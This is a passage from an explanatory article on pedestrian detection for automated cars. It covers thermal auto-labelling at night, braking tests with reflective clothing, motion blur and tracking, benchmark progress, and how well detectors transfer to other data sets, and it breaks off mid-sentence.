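People labelling night images face the same difficulty as the detector, since they can't draw a box around someone they can't see. Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026), in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, got around this by mounting a thermal camera beside a colour camera on a car roof. Pedestrians stand out in a thermal image because they are usually warmer than the street. The researchers drove for 60 hours around Helsinki and Espoo in low light, and then labelled the colour images automatically:

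1. A detector trained on thermal images finds people in the thermal image.
2. Software keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25 and a height of at least 2% of the image. If an image also contains a confident but smaller box, the software discards the whole image, since an unlabelled person would count as background in training.
3. The software copies the remaining boxes onto the colour image taken within 10 milliseconds of the thermal one.
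4. A colour detector trains on the result and afterwards works without the thermal camera.

This produced 51,483 training images with 216,466 boxes. The researchers tested the colour detector, a YOLOv11 model, on a separate route with 1,173 people labelled by hand. Training on these images raised its average precision from 0.20 to 0.28 and lowered its log-average miss rate from 81.5% to 75.0%. Training on 441 hand-labelled images instead made it slightly worse than before.

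Bouzoulas and colleagues compared filter settings on the same images used for the final test, so 0.28 is somewhat inflated. The gain still looks real, because all ten settings they tried with these labels beat the original detector. A second colour detector, RF-DETR, improved much less with the same labels, from 0.20 to 0.22. A general-purpose model, SAM3, labelled the thermal images poorly, and with its labels the YOLOv11 detector's average precision dropped to 0.13.

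Even the best version detected only 21% of people, up from 15%, at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms. Many of these people were far away and very dark in the images, which makes this a much harder test than EuroCity Persons. The copied boxes were also slightly out of place, because the two cameras sit side by side and their images line up exactly only at 20 m.

### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

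Detector scores don't show whether a car will brake. Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars at night. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult mannequin walked across. The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was either dark (0 lux) or lit by towers to 10 or 20 lux.

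The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in one of 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100% means that the car stopped in time. These are the results with low beams:

| Clothing | Honda, 0 lux | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, 0 lux | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
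|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure averages at most six runs, so the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing may be chance. The result for the strips is less likely to be chance, because neither car slowed at any light level. When the mannequin wore black on the unlit road, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

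Kidd and Spivey put the strips on black clothing, but road workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent material. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested that combination later the same year in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It used four newer cars, again at 40 km/h at night with low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

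| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of all four models hit the target in every night run, so 12 successes out of 20 is a big improvement. High-visibility clothing raised the total only to 13, but it seems to have helped the Malibu and hurt the Accord. The Accord responded to the target in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, a split that uneven would still happen about one time in twelve. Chance is a less likely explanation given the CR-V results, because that car is also a Honda and also did not respond to reflective clothing. By day the Accord stopped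 for both outfits every time, which suggests that the problem is how the material looks under headlamps.

Reflective strips send light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. Seen from near the headlamps, a strip can be more than a thousand times as bright as black cloth. If the exposure is long enough to show the cloth, the strips turn pure white, and if it is short enough to show detail in the strips, the cloth turns black. Either way, the strips have far stronger edges than the body.

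Nobody has shown that this is why the cars failed to brake, and IIHS calls the cause unclear. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate segments instead of a whole person. They also suspect that standard test mannequins encourage carmakers to design for a narrow range of appearances. The mannequins in IIHS's ratings wear black shirts and blue trousers.

Reflective strips on a pedestrian's wrists, knees and ankles help human drivers because the strips move together in a pattern that people quickly recognise as walking. A detector that examines each image separately can't use that pattern, and in a single image the strips may appear only as a few bright bars.

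## How does movement change the evidence from one moment to the next?

A walking adult takes about two steps a second, so a camera that takes 20 images a second records roughly ten postures per step. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart, so the same walker may become harder and easier to detect with every step.

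A pedestrian's limb movements, her path across the scene and the car's own motion all change the data. The table shows what changes in the 0.05 seconds between two images as an adult crosses 20 m ahead of the example camera.

| Source of change | What moves | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | Swinging foot, at about 3.75 m/s | 16 pixels |
| Travel | Body, at 1.5 m/s | 6 pixels |
| Car turning at 20° per second | Whole scene | 29 pixels |
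| Car driving forward at 50 km/h | Whole scene | Her height grows from 141 to 146 pixels |

A walking pedestrian's foot stands still for about 60% of each stride, so it has to move faster than her body during the rest. The car's turn shifts her position in its view much further than her own walking does, so software can't determine whether she is moving unless it accounts for the car's motion.

### Blur

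A camera collects light for a short time, and anything that moves during that time leaves a smear. For movement straight across the view, *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to

$$b = \frac{f v t}{Z}$$

where $b$ is the length of the smear in pixels, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $v$ the speed, $t$ the exposure time and $Z$ the distance. When the car turns, the smear near the middle of the image is $f\omega t$, where $\omega$ is the turning rate in radians per second. Distance doesn't appear in that expression.

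| Movement | 1/240 s | 1/60 s | 1/30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking at 1.5 m/s, 20 m away | 0.5 pixels | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Child running at 4 m/s, 5 m away | 6 pixels | 22 pixels | 44 pixels |
| Car turning at 20° per second | 2 pixels | 10 pixels | 19 pixels |

At 1/60 s, the adult's smear is small compared with her width of 42 pixels. The child is about 100 pixels wide, so the blur softens the outline but leaves most of the body. When the car turns, blur obscures distant people more than near ones. The woman at 80 m is about 10 pixels wide, so a smear of the same length mixes nearly all of her with the background. Her arm, 2 pixels wide, keeps about a fifth of its contrast.

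In daylight, a one-millisecond exposure keeps all three smears below 1.5 pixels. In the earlier night example, quadrupling the exposure separated the dark coat from its background, but it also makes every smear four times as long.

Research on robots and drones gives some idea of how blur affects detectors. *LOVON* (2025) describes a legged robot whose detector lost its target in many images while the robot ran, although the target stayed in view. Replacing blurred images with the last sharp one and smoothing the confidence scores raised the share of usable images by 25%. A car could do the same, but it would then react to an old image. In *AegisBench* (2026), which tested detectors on degraded aerial photographs, most kinds of degradation made the detectors miss people but did not much shift the boxes around those they still found. Motion blur was an exception on one set of images, where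 it also shifted the remaining boxes. People look very small in aerial photographs, so blur probably harms detection less at street level.

### Rows and sweeps

Many inexpensive car cameras record an image row by row from top to bottom, with a constant delay between rows (*Minimal Solvers for Monocular Rolling Shutter Compensation under Ackermann Motion*, 2017). Suppose the example camera has 1,080 rows and takes 1/30 s to read them. The running child fills 333 rows, which take about 10 milliseconds to read. In that time the child moves 14 pixels sideways, so the feet appear that much further along than the head, a slant of a little over two degrees. For the walking adult at 20 m, the shift is only half a pixel.

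In *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect in a virtual city by taking each row of an image from a slightly later moment than the one before. They trained and tested detectors on slanted and normal images separately. Under the usual 50% overlap rule, YOLOv8 had an average precision of 0.82 on both. Its average score under stricter overlap rules was 0.60 on normal images and 0.44 on slanted ones.

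Hu and colleagues conclude that the distortion makes boxes harder to place. However, people drew the boxes on the slanted images, while the simulator generated exact boxes for the normal ones. When the pedestrians moved ten times as fast, the gap shrank from 0.16 to 0.13, even though the distortion was much greater. Differences in labelling may explain much of the gap.

Lidar has a similar problem, because a sweep usually takes about a tenth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.38 m between the start and end of a sweep, according to *LiDAR point clouds correction acquired from a moving car* (2017), and a turn of 25° per second displaces points 50 m away by 2.19 m. Software can correct for this if it has data on the car's motion. *SMORE* (2024) notes that the popular driving data sets include this correction, but nearly all still contain distortion caused by other moving objects. Removing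 that distortion requires each object's velocity (*Lidar with Velocity*, 2021), which the car still has to estimate.

This distortion is usually small for pedestrians. A spinning lidar passes over a person 0.5 m wide and 20 m away in less than half a millisecond. But if the sweep starts and ends on a walking person, the two sets of points lie 15 cm apart.

### Detections that come and go

Even without blur, a detector's output can change sharply between almost identical images. Abrecht and colleagues call this a form of brittleness, in which a detector may report an object only sporadically over a short video, or its confidence may vary widely. Because the detector reports only objects that score above a threshold, a small drop in confidence can make a pedestrian disappear. If the threshold is 0.5 and she scores 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 in three successive images, the detector misses her in the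 second. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes the same flicker breaking up the tracks of objects whose appearance hardly changes.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, measured this instability on Waymo's public driving data. They compared a detector's boxes for the same object in consecutive frames:

$$SI = SI_c \times \frac{SI_l + SI_e + SI_h}{3}$$

The four terms measure how steady the confidence, location, size and heading are, and a perfectly steady detector scores 100%. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored 80.5% for vehicles and 68.4% for pedestrians. The pedestrian score is lower partly because pedestrians are smaller and the location term uses overlap. A sideways jump of 10 cm reduces the overlap to 0.90 for a car 1.9 m wide, but to 0.78 for a pedestrian's box 0.8 m wide.

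A detector that is more stable from frame to frame isn't always more accurate. TransFusion and VoxelNeXt had almost the same accuracy for pedestrians, 76.5 and 76.2, but stability scores of 69.1 and 74.7. When Wang and colleagues trained CenterPoint to make similar errors in neighbouring frames, the setting that raised its pedestrian stability score the most, to 73.1, lowered its accuracy from 69.5 to 67.8. A milder setting improved both stability and accuracy.

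Camera movement explains only part of such flicker. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that 30% of pixels in drone video changed label between successive sampled images. Correcting for the drone's motion reduced this only to 26%.

The label a car's software gives an object can also change from one moment to the next. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition in a moving car, attributes this to blur, the camera's row-by-row readout, passing obstructions and oncoming headlights, among other causes. Its software locks a label once the evidence is consistent and changes it only after enough contrary evidence. The same method could prevent a pedestrian from being briefly labelled a cyclist, but it would also make a wrong label last longer.

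### How a tracker follows someone

A tracker has to turn this uneven output into one continuous record per person. Suppose a woman is 3 m from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and the detector runs ten times a second.

1. The tracker extends her motion by 0.1 s and predicts that she will be 2.85 m from the path.
2. It pairs its predictions for everyone with the new detections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Her detection is at 2.95 m, 10 cm from the prediction.
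3. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the detection. With a weight of 0.4, the new position is 2.89 m. An error of 10 cm in 0.1 s suggests that her speed is off by 1 m/s. With a weight of 0.1, her estimated speed falls to 1.4 m/s.
4. A detection that fits no track starts a tentative one. A track without a detection continues along its predicted path, and the tracker deletes it after too many misses.

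A Kalman filter calculates the weights in step 3 from the errors it expects in its predictions and in the detections.

The limits in step 4 vary a good deal. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar tracker that needs three matches to confirm a track within 50 m, and allows five missed sweeps, or half a second. The example tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object after nine consecutive misses.

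One missed detection can have a lasting effect, because a tracker may delete the object and then treat it as new when it is next detected (*Albireo*, 2026). If a new track needs three matches at ten images a second, the person is missing from the output for 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m. *Albireo* keeps tracking objects it recently detected with high confidence for up to two missed images. Waiting for five or eight missed images made the results worse, because boxes stayed where the objects no longer were.

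Deleting a track also discards its speed. If each position has a typical error of 10 cm, a new speed estimate from two detections 0.1 s apart has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, about as fast as the woman is walking. Matching her to someone half a metre away makes her measured speed jump by 5 m/s, although the weights in step 3 would reduce the jump to 0.5 m/s.

The tracker in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) accepts a speed only if it is consistent across two successive steps, and sets small speeds to zero. This suppresses false movement but could make a slow walker look stationary. The tracker matches detections only within the same class, so if the detector relabels a pedestrian as a cyclist, she gets a new track with no history. Changing labels or lost tracks occurred in serious crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

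Errors in estimating the car's own motion also produce false speeds. If the estimated turning rate is off by 1° per second, a stationary person 40 m away seems to move sideways at 0.7 m/s. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) tested tracking using motion estimated from the car's cameras instead of its recorded motion. The tracking score fell from 43.6 to 40.5 out of 100, and even with perfect boxes and identities it was only 83.8. Motion sensors can help. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that position estimates ten times a second missed the car's quick pitching and rolling, so the study used a motion sensor that took 50 readings a second.

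### What several images can reveal

Movement also gives a detector more evidence. A woman walking behind a row of parked cars may show her head in one image and her legs in the next. Combining several images also reduces noise relative to the signal. For the dark coat at 80 m, the difference from the background was 10 photons per pixel, with fluctuations of about 8. Adding four aligned images gives a difference of 40 with fluctuations of about 17, without the motion blur of a longer exposure. But the software has to align the images with the moving person.

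One simple method is to give a detector several consecutive images at once. Quan, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) did this with crowds filmed by fixed cameras in *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos*. Lidar detectors can similarly merge several sweeps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Waymo in *STELLAR*, and point out that changing viewpoints help reconstruct partly hidden objects. The table gives scores for pedestrians out of 100, which aren't comparable between studies.

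| Study and detector | Fewest frames | More frames |
|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, small YOLOv7 | 79.7 (one) | 87.3 (three, spaced apart) |
| Quan and colleagues, large YOLOv7 | 88.2 (one) | 87.9 (three, consecutive) |
| Wang and colleagues, CenterPoint | 69.5 (one) | 75.2 (two), 75.4 (four) |
| Li and colleagues, STELLAR | 69.2 (two) | 71.7 (four), 72.3 (eight) |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few frames. The large YOLOv7 did not improve with extra images, perhaps because it already found most of the people they could reveal. The two lidar scores also depend on predicting the correct heading, which is easier to infer from movement, so some of the gain may come from better heading estimates rather than from finding more people.

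Longer sequences helped *Foundation4D*, a camera-only system. Its average score for people, riders and three kinds of vehicle rose from 37.0 with two moments to 47.0 with 32, spanning about two seconds. However, these sequences include images taken after the moment being analyzed, which a car on the road wouldn't have yet. Other designs carry results forward instead. *PQR3D*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), moves high-confidence candidates from earlier images along their estimated paths and looks for them in the current one.

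Combining lidar sweeps can help most when a single sweep records very little of the pedestrian. Narasimhan and colleagues tested four lidar detectors on moving pedestrians 200 to 400 m away, and all four scored zero with a single sweep. With five sweeps, CenterPoint scored 4 out of 100 and TransFusion scored 24. But five sweeps take half a second, during which a car at 97 km/h travels 13 m. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s also moves 0.6 m between the first and last sweeps, which blurs the combined points.

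Movement can even reveal an object that the detector can't classify. *Real-Time Truly-Coupled Lidar-Inertial Motion Correction and Spatiotemporal Dynamic Object Detection* (2024) picks out moving lidar points without any trained classes, which might help detect someone in an unfamiliar costume. But movement alone isn't a reliable way to find pedestrians. Narasimhan and colleagues built a detector that looked for points moving towards or away from the car at more than 0.7 m/s, and it found almost no pedestrians. The pedestrians returned too few points and often moved too slowly, and someone crossing at a right angle has almost no speed towards or away from the car.

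The rhythm of walking is more specific to people. *Strip-Fusion* (2026), which combines different kinds of camera image over time, cites earlier work on detecting pedestrians by their periodic motion. But each step takes about half a second, and the child behind the van was visible for only 0.67 seconds, little more than one step, before reaching the car's path.

### When a pedestrian changes course

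A car can detect and track someone perfectly and still predict the wrong path. The tracker used by Narasimhan and colleagues assumes that speed and rate of turn stay constant between sweeps. This works well for a tenth of a second, but a similar assumption can be badly wrong over two seconds. The table assumes that the pedestrian changes speed or direction instantly.

| Before | Next two seconds | Predicted movement | Actual movement | Error |
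|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | Stops | 3 m forward | None | 3 m |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | Turns back | 3 m forward | 3 m back | 6 m |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | Runs at 4 m/s | 3 m forward | 8 m forward | 5 m |
| Standing still | Starts walking | None | 3 m forward | 3 m |

The tracker also takes time to register the change. With the weights from the earlier example and exact detections, if a woman stops abruptly, the tracker still estimates her speed at 0.9 m/s after 0.3 seconds and 0.4 m/s after half a second. Larger weights would respond sooner but turn more of the detector's jitter into false changes of speed.

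Better detection can't remove these errors, because every box in the example is already in the right place. Prediction software can use other clues, such as a nearby crossing. But someone waiting at the kerb may look the same whether she is about to step out or let the car pass. The planner then has to allow for both, for example by slowing the car before she moves.

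## How much of the variation have trained detectors learned to handle?

A detector should report a pedestrian even if she is crouching, in shade or half behind a parked car. Researchers call this invariance, meaning that the answer stays the same when the input changes. Dalal and Triggs built some invariance into their gradient features by hand. A neural detector gets a little of it from its design and has to learn the rest from examples.

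### Learning from labelled examples

A neural network turns pixels into scores by means of millions of weights. To train one, software runs it on a labelled image and calculates a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong. For a box that contains a pedestrian, a common loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the network's confidence that the box holds one. At $p = 0.2$ the loss is 1.6, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.1. The software then moves each weight $w$ slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss $L$:

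$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The software repeats this over many thousands of images.

Suppose the training images show some people in dark coats and others in pale ones. A weight that raises the score for dark cloth helps with the dark coats and hurts with the pale ones, so training favours features that both groups share, such as the outline of the head and shoulders. If every pedestrian in the images wore a dark coat, the network could rely on dark cloth and still perform well on those images.

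### What the design handles

Many detectors pass the image through layers of small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. The network applies the same weights at every position, so if a pedestrian appears 50 pixels further right, the filter's responses also move 50 pixels right. Many networks also include pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

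The table shows a light figure three pixels wide on a nine-pixel strip. The filter subtracts each pixel from the next, and pooling keeps the larger of each pair of responses.

| Figure starts at | Brightness | Filter responses | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 −1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 −1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Pixel 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 −1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |

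Moving the figure from pixel 2 to pixel 3 does not change the pooled output. Moving it to pixel 4 shifts the output by one place, and later layers also apply the same filters at every position. So a network that has learned to recognise someone on the left of the image can recognise the same view on the right.

Few other changes come free:

| Change | How a detector learns to tolerate it |
|---|---|
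| Position in the image | Shared filters, by design |
| Size in the image | Partly by design, with candidate boxes of several sizes, and partly from examples |
| Mirror image, overall colour | Altered copies of training images |
| Posture, viewing direction, clothing, obstacles | Real or synthetic examples |

Detector design can't restore missing detail either. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) investigated why a leading detector gave small figures low scores. They concluded that the figures had too few pixels, after finding that neither blur nor low contrast explained the scores.

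### Altered copies and invented scenes

Altered copies of training images take little work to make because the labels carry over. Braun and colleagues flipped their images, resized them and randomly shifted the red, green and blue values. Flipping can make someone walking left appear to walk right, but none of these changes can make a standing person appear to kneel.

To imitate blur and occlusion, Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023), in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, blended pairs of training images, giving each 40 to 60% of the weight and keeping the bounding boxes from both. On CityPersons, blending lowered the log-average miss rate for small pedestrians from 10.8% to 8.6%, but the rate for heavily occluded ones stayed at 32.7%. With a second, smaller network, the rate for heavily occluded pedestrians fell by only half a percentage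 point. Perhaps blending imitates occlusion poorly because it makes a person see-through instead of hiding part of them.

Developers can also generate artificial scenes. Braun and colleagues describe earlier work that rendered unusual pedestrians with a game engine and used a second network to pick out the realistic images. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) lists a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex among the scenes Waymo's simulator has generated, but gives no figure for how much such scenes improve pedestrian detection.

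### From 44% to under 1%

Zhang and colleagues reviewed detectors that still used hand-designed features. On Caltech, a set of street videos from Los Angeles, these detectors had log-average miss rates from 44.2% to 18.5%, with the lowest rate from a 2015 detector. *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reached 9.6% with features that a network had learned from pixels, and 7.3% on corrected labels. *PedHunter* (2019) reached 2.3%, and Khan and colleagues reached 0.87%.

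All these scores come from the "reasonable" subset. The next table adds heavily hidden people. Its Caltech and CityPersons rows come from Khan and colleagues, and the others come from EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, the leaderboard at TU Delft. The limits for "heavily hidden" differ slightly between data sets.

| Data set | Earlier detector | Reasonable | Heavily hidden | Later detector | Reasonable | Heavily hidden |
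|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | ALFNet (2018) | 6.1% | 51.0% | LSFM (2023) | 1.0% | 19.5% |
| CityPersons, test set | Faster R-CNN (2017) | 13.0% | 50.5% | LSFM (2023) | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| EuroCity Persons, day | Faster R-CNN (2019) | 10.1% | 38.1% | SPNet (2020) | 4.2% | 21.6% |
| EuroCity Persons, night | Faster R-CNN (2019) | 20.1% | 70.1% | SPNet (2020) | 6.6% | 23.1% |

LSFM is Khan and colleagues' detector. It trained on EuroCity Persons before Caltech, so part of its lead there comes from extra data.

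Miss rates for heavily hidden people have fallen by half or more in three of the four rows, but they remain 3.5 to 20 times as high as for the easier group. Heavily hidden people made up almost a third of the pedestrians in one CityPersons test, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. EuroCity Persons no longer accepts entries, and its winning score dates from March 2020. George and colleagues tested YOLO26x in 2026 and got almost the same daytime results as the winner. On CrowdHuman's crowd photographs, *PedHunter* had a miss rate of 39.5% in 2019, and Bouzoulas and colleagues gave 38.9% as the state of the art in October 2026. Researchers may have reached the limits of what single images show, or may have moved on to other benchmarks.

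### Do detectors now match people?

In 2016, trained detectors were clearly worse than people at finding pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to mark the pedestrians in the Caltech test images, shown in random order so that the experts could not use movement as a clue. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. Braun and colleagues still cited that gap in 2019.

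The tenfold gap between detectors and human experts has closed on Caltech. The experts' miss rate is 0.88%, and Khan and colleagues' detector scored 0.87%, a difference too small to be meaningful. If anything, the comparison favours the experts, because Zhang and colleagues reused some of the experts' boxes in the corrected labels.

But the tie applies only to reasonably large and visible pedestrians, by day, in images of 640 by 480 pixels. The human viewers also saw only single pictures. A driver sees continuous movement in much finer detail, and can watch a gap between two vans after seeing a child run behind them. So matching people on this one easy set of still images falls far short of matching an attentive driver.

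### Moving to another data set

A car has to detect people in streets that its training images don't show. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues simulated this by training detectors on one data set and scoring them on another. In *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022), they repeated the test with a transformer, a newer kind of network that compares distant parts of an image directly. The table gives log-average miss rates for pedestrians in the "reasonable" category.

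| Detector | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet, for pedestrians | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP, for pedestrians | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| Cascade R-CNN, general-purpose | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN with a transformer | 8.0% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 41.9% |

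The last column shows the most dramatic results, but they partly reflect the lack of variety in Caltech's training images. By Hasan and colleagues' count, these show only 1,273 different people, against 19,238 in CityPersons. The second column is better evidence of a problem with the detectors, since CityPersons is more varied. Training on CityPersons instead of Caltech more than doubled both specialised detectors' miss rates on Caltech's test images, while the general-purpose detector's miss rate rose much less.

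Hasan and colleagues attribute detectors' poor performance on new data sets to adjustments that suit only one, such as fixed shapes for candidate boxes. They tested Faster R-CNN with and without its adjustments for pedestrians. After training on CityPersons, the adjusted version had a lower miss rate on CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%) but a higher one on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%).

Detectors also learn the errors in their training labels, which can raise their scores on a benchmark with the same errors. Caltech's original annotators marked people in some video frames, and software filled in the boxes for the frames between. Because people bob up and down as they walk, many boxes ended up slightly out of place. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on these labels and again on corrected ones. The version trained on the original labels had a typical overlap of 0.80 with the faulty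 test boxes and 0.77 with the accurate ones. The version trained on corrected labels had typical overlaps of 0.76 and 0.85.

Differences in box shape also hurt detectors' scores. Every CityPersons box is 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, but EuroCity Persons boxes fit each body. If a narrow figure's box is a quarter as wide as it is tall, a centred CityPersons-style box of the same height overlaps it by 61%. That passes the 50% rule but leaves little room for any other error. This mismatch may explain some of the gap Braun and colleagues found on EuroCity Persons, where a detector had a miss rate of 7.3% after training on that set and 31.6% after training on CityPersons, although the two sets came from similar cameras.

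A detector's accuracy also depends on where its training images were taken. Braun and colleagues compared western and eastern central Europe, with similar weather, seasons and numbers of people in both. On eastern streets, a detector trained on eastern images missed 9.2% of pedestrians, and one trained on western images missed 11.2%. The gap between these neighbouring countries is small but statistically significant.

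Varied training data can more than make up for these differences. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a set of surveillance and street pictures, and then on EuroCity Persons. Its miss rate on Caltech was 2.5%, compared with 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. On CityPersons the rate fell from 11.2% to 9.7%, but it did not improve for heavily hidden people.

A large training set isn't enough on its own. Open Images contains 3.2 million labelled people, mostly large figures in ordinary photographs, but a detector that Braun and colleagues trained on it alone missed 52% of pedestrians on EuroCity Persons. Newer detectors don't always transfer better to other datasets. After training on EuroCity Persons, Khan and colleagues' detector had a lower miss rate than an older Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons (9.4% against 10.9%) but a higher one on Caltech (13.1% against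 8.1%).

### What do pictures from the web add?

Developers can pretrain a network on web pictures, so that it learns about people before it trains on any driving data. In *DINOv3* (2025), a pretrained network with unchanged weights, plus a fairly small detector trained on top, set a new record on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. Its lead was especially large on a test set of unusual images, but these scores are averages over all of COCO's classes, so they don't show how well it finds pedestrians.

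The choice of pretrained model can matter most in unfamiliar conditions. *GIFT* (2026) compares detectors trained only on clear daytime driving scenes. Two of them used pretrained networks without changing their weights. From clear daylight to rainy nights, average precision fell from 69.7 to 28.8 out of 100 for the detector using SAM, and from 71.2 to 42.6 for the one using DINOv2. A better way of adapting DINOv2 raised its average over four unfamiliar conditions from 54.1 to 59.4. These figures also combine several classes of road user.

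For rare kinds of pedestrian, the clearest figures come from the self-driving company Waabi. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, combined a lidar detector with OWLv2, a model that has learned from more than 10 billion pairs of images and text:

1. The lidar detector proposes boxes in three dimensions.
2. OWLv2 searches the camera images for objects that match a written description.
3. The software places OWLv2's flat boxes in three dimensions, using lidar and a second pretrained network that estimates the distance of every pixel.
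4. A final stage compares all the candidates with the image and lidar data and decides what each one is.

The table compares average precision with an earlier method for rare objects on nuScenes, a large set of urban driving data.

| Class | Earlier method | FOMO-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Construction worker | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| Pushchair | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Child | 8.8 | 29.8 |

The score for children more than tripled but is still less than a third of the score for adults. The low score overstates the danger, though, because a child labeled as an adult counts as an error. Yang and colleagues show an example in which the lidar detector made this mistake. A car would still brake for a mislabeled child, although it might predict the child's movements badly.

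To test whether web pretraining was responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images. The average score for the rarest classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, though pretraining may not explain the whole drop because the two models also differ in design. On motorways, where pedestrians are rare, the pedestrian score rose from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7 with the team's method. Two older ways of combining OWLv2's detections with lidar brought no gain there, so adding a good image model doesn't automatically improve detection.

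FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings, or training a smaller model to imitate it. But labels from a general-purpose model need checking, since Bouzoulas and colleagues got a worse detector when they used one to label their thermal images.

### Models that steer

Models that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan often include a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. Waymo trained one with the help of Google's Gemini and uses it to help with rare and complicated scenes, alongside a faster component that fuses the sensor data. Waymo's description gives no miss rate for pedestrians, with or without the vision-language model. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports fewer crashes than human drivers have, but that result covers the whole car rather than pedestrian detection alone.

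Public tests of such models don't fill the gap. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 short Waymo recordings of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. People rated possible paths for the car, and a model scores well if its plan resembles a highly rated one. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the best published scores, which range from 7.8 to 8.1 out of 10.

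Each score is an average over eleven kinds of scene. A model could score well by staying in its lane at a sensible speed without detecting a person on the pavement. The scores therefore show that the models plan fairly well in unusual situations, but not how many pedestrians they miss.

### Will more data be enough?

The best evidence for collecting more data comes from Braun and colleagues, who trained detectors on growing portions of EuroCity Persons. The miss rate fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of images, with no sign of levelling off. They projected that doubling the 110,000 training pedestrians would cut the miss rate from 9.4% to about 7.6%. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites several studies in which prediction and planning also improved predictably with more driving data.

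If each doubling of the labelled pedestrians in the training data cut the miss rate by about a fifth, reaching 1% would take roughly 160 million of them, and reaching 0.1% about 300 billion. Better designs can also lower the miss rate at every training set size. SPNet reached 4.2% on EuroCity Persons without any extra street images.

Other researchers doubt that collection alone can ever cover rare appearances. Suppose some kind of appearance, such as a person in a particular costume, makes up a share $q$ of all pedestrians. The chance that it never occurs among $N$ randomly chosen training pedestrians is

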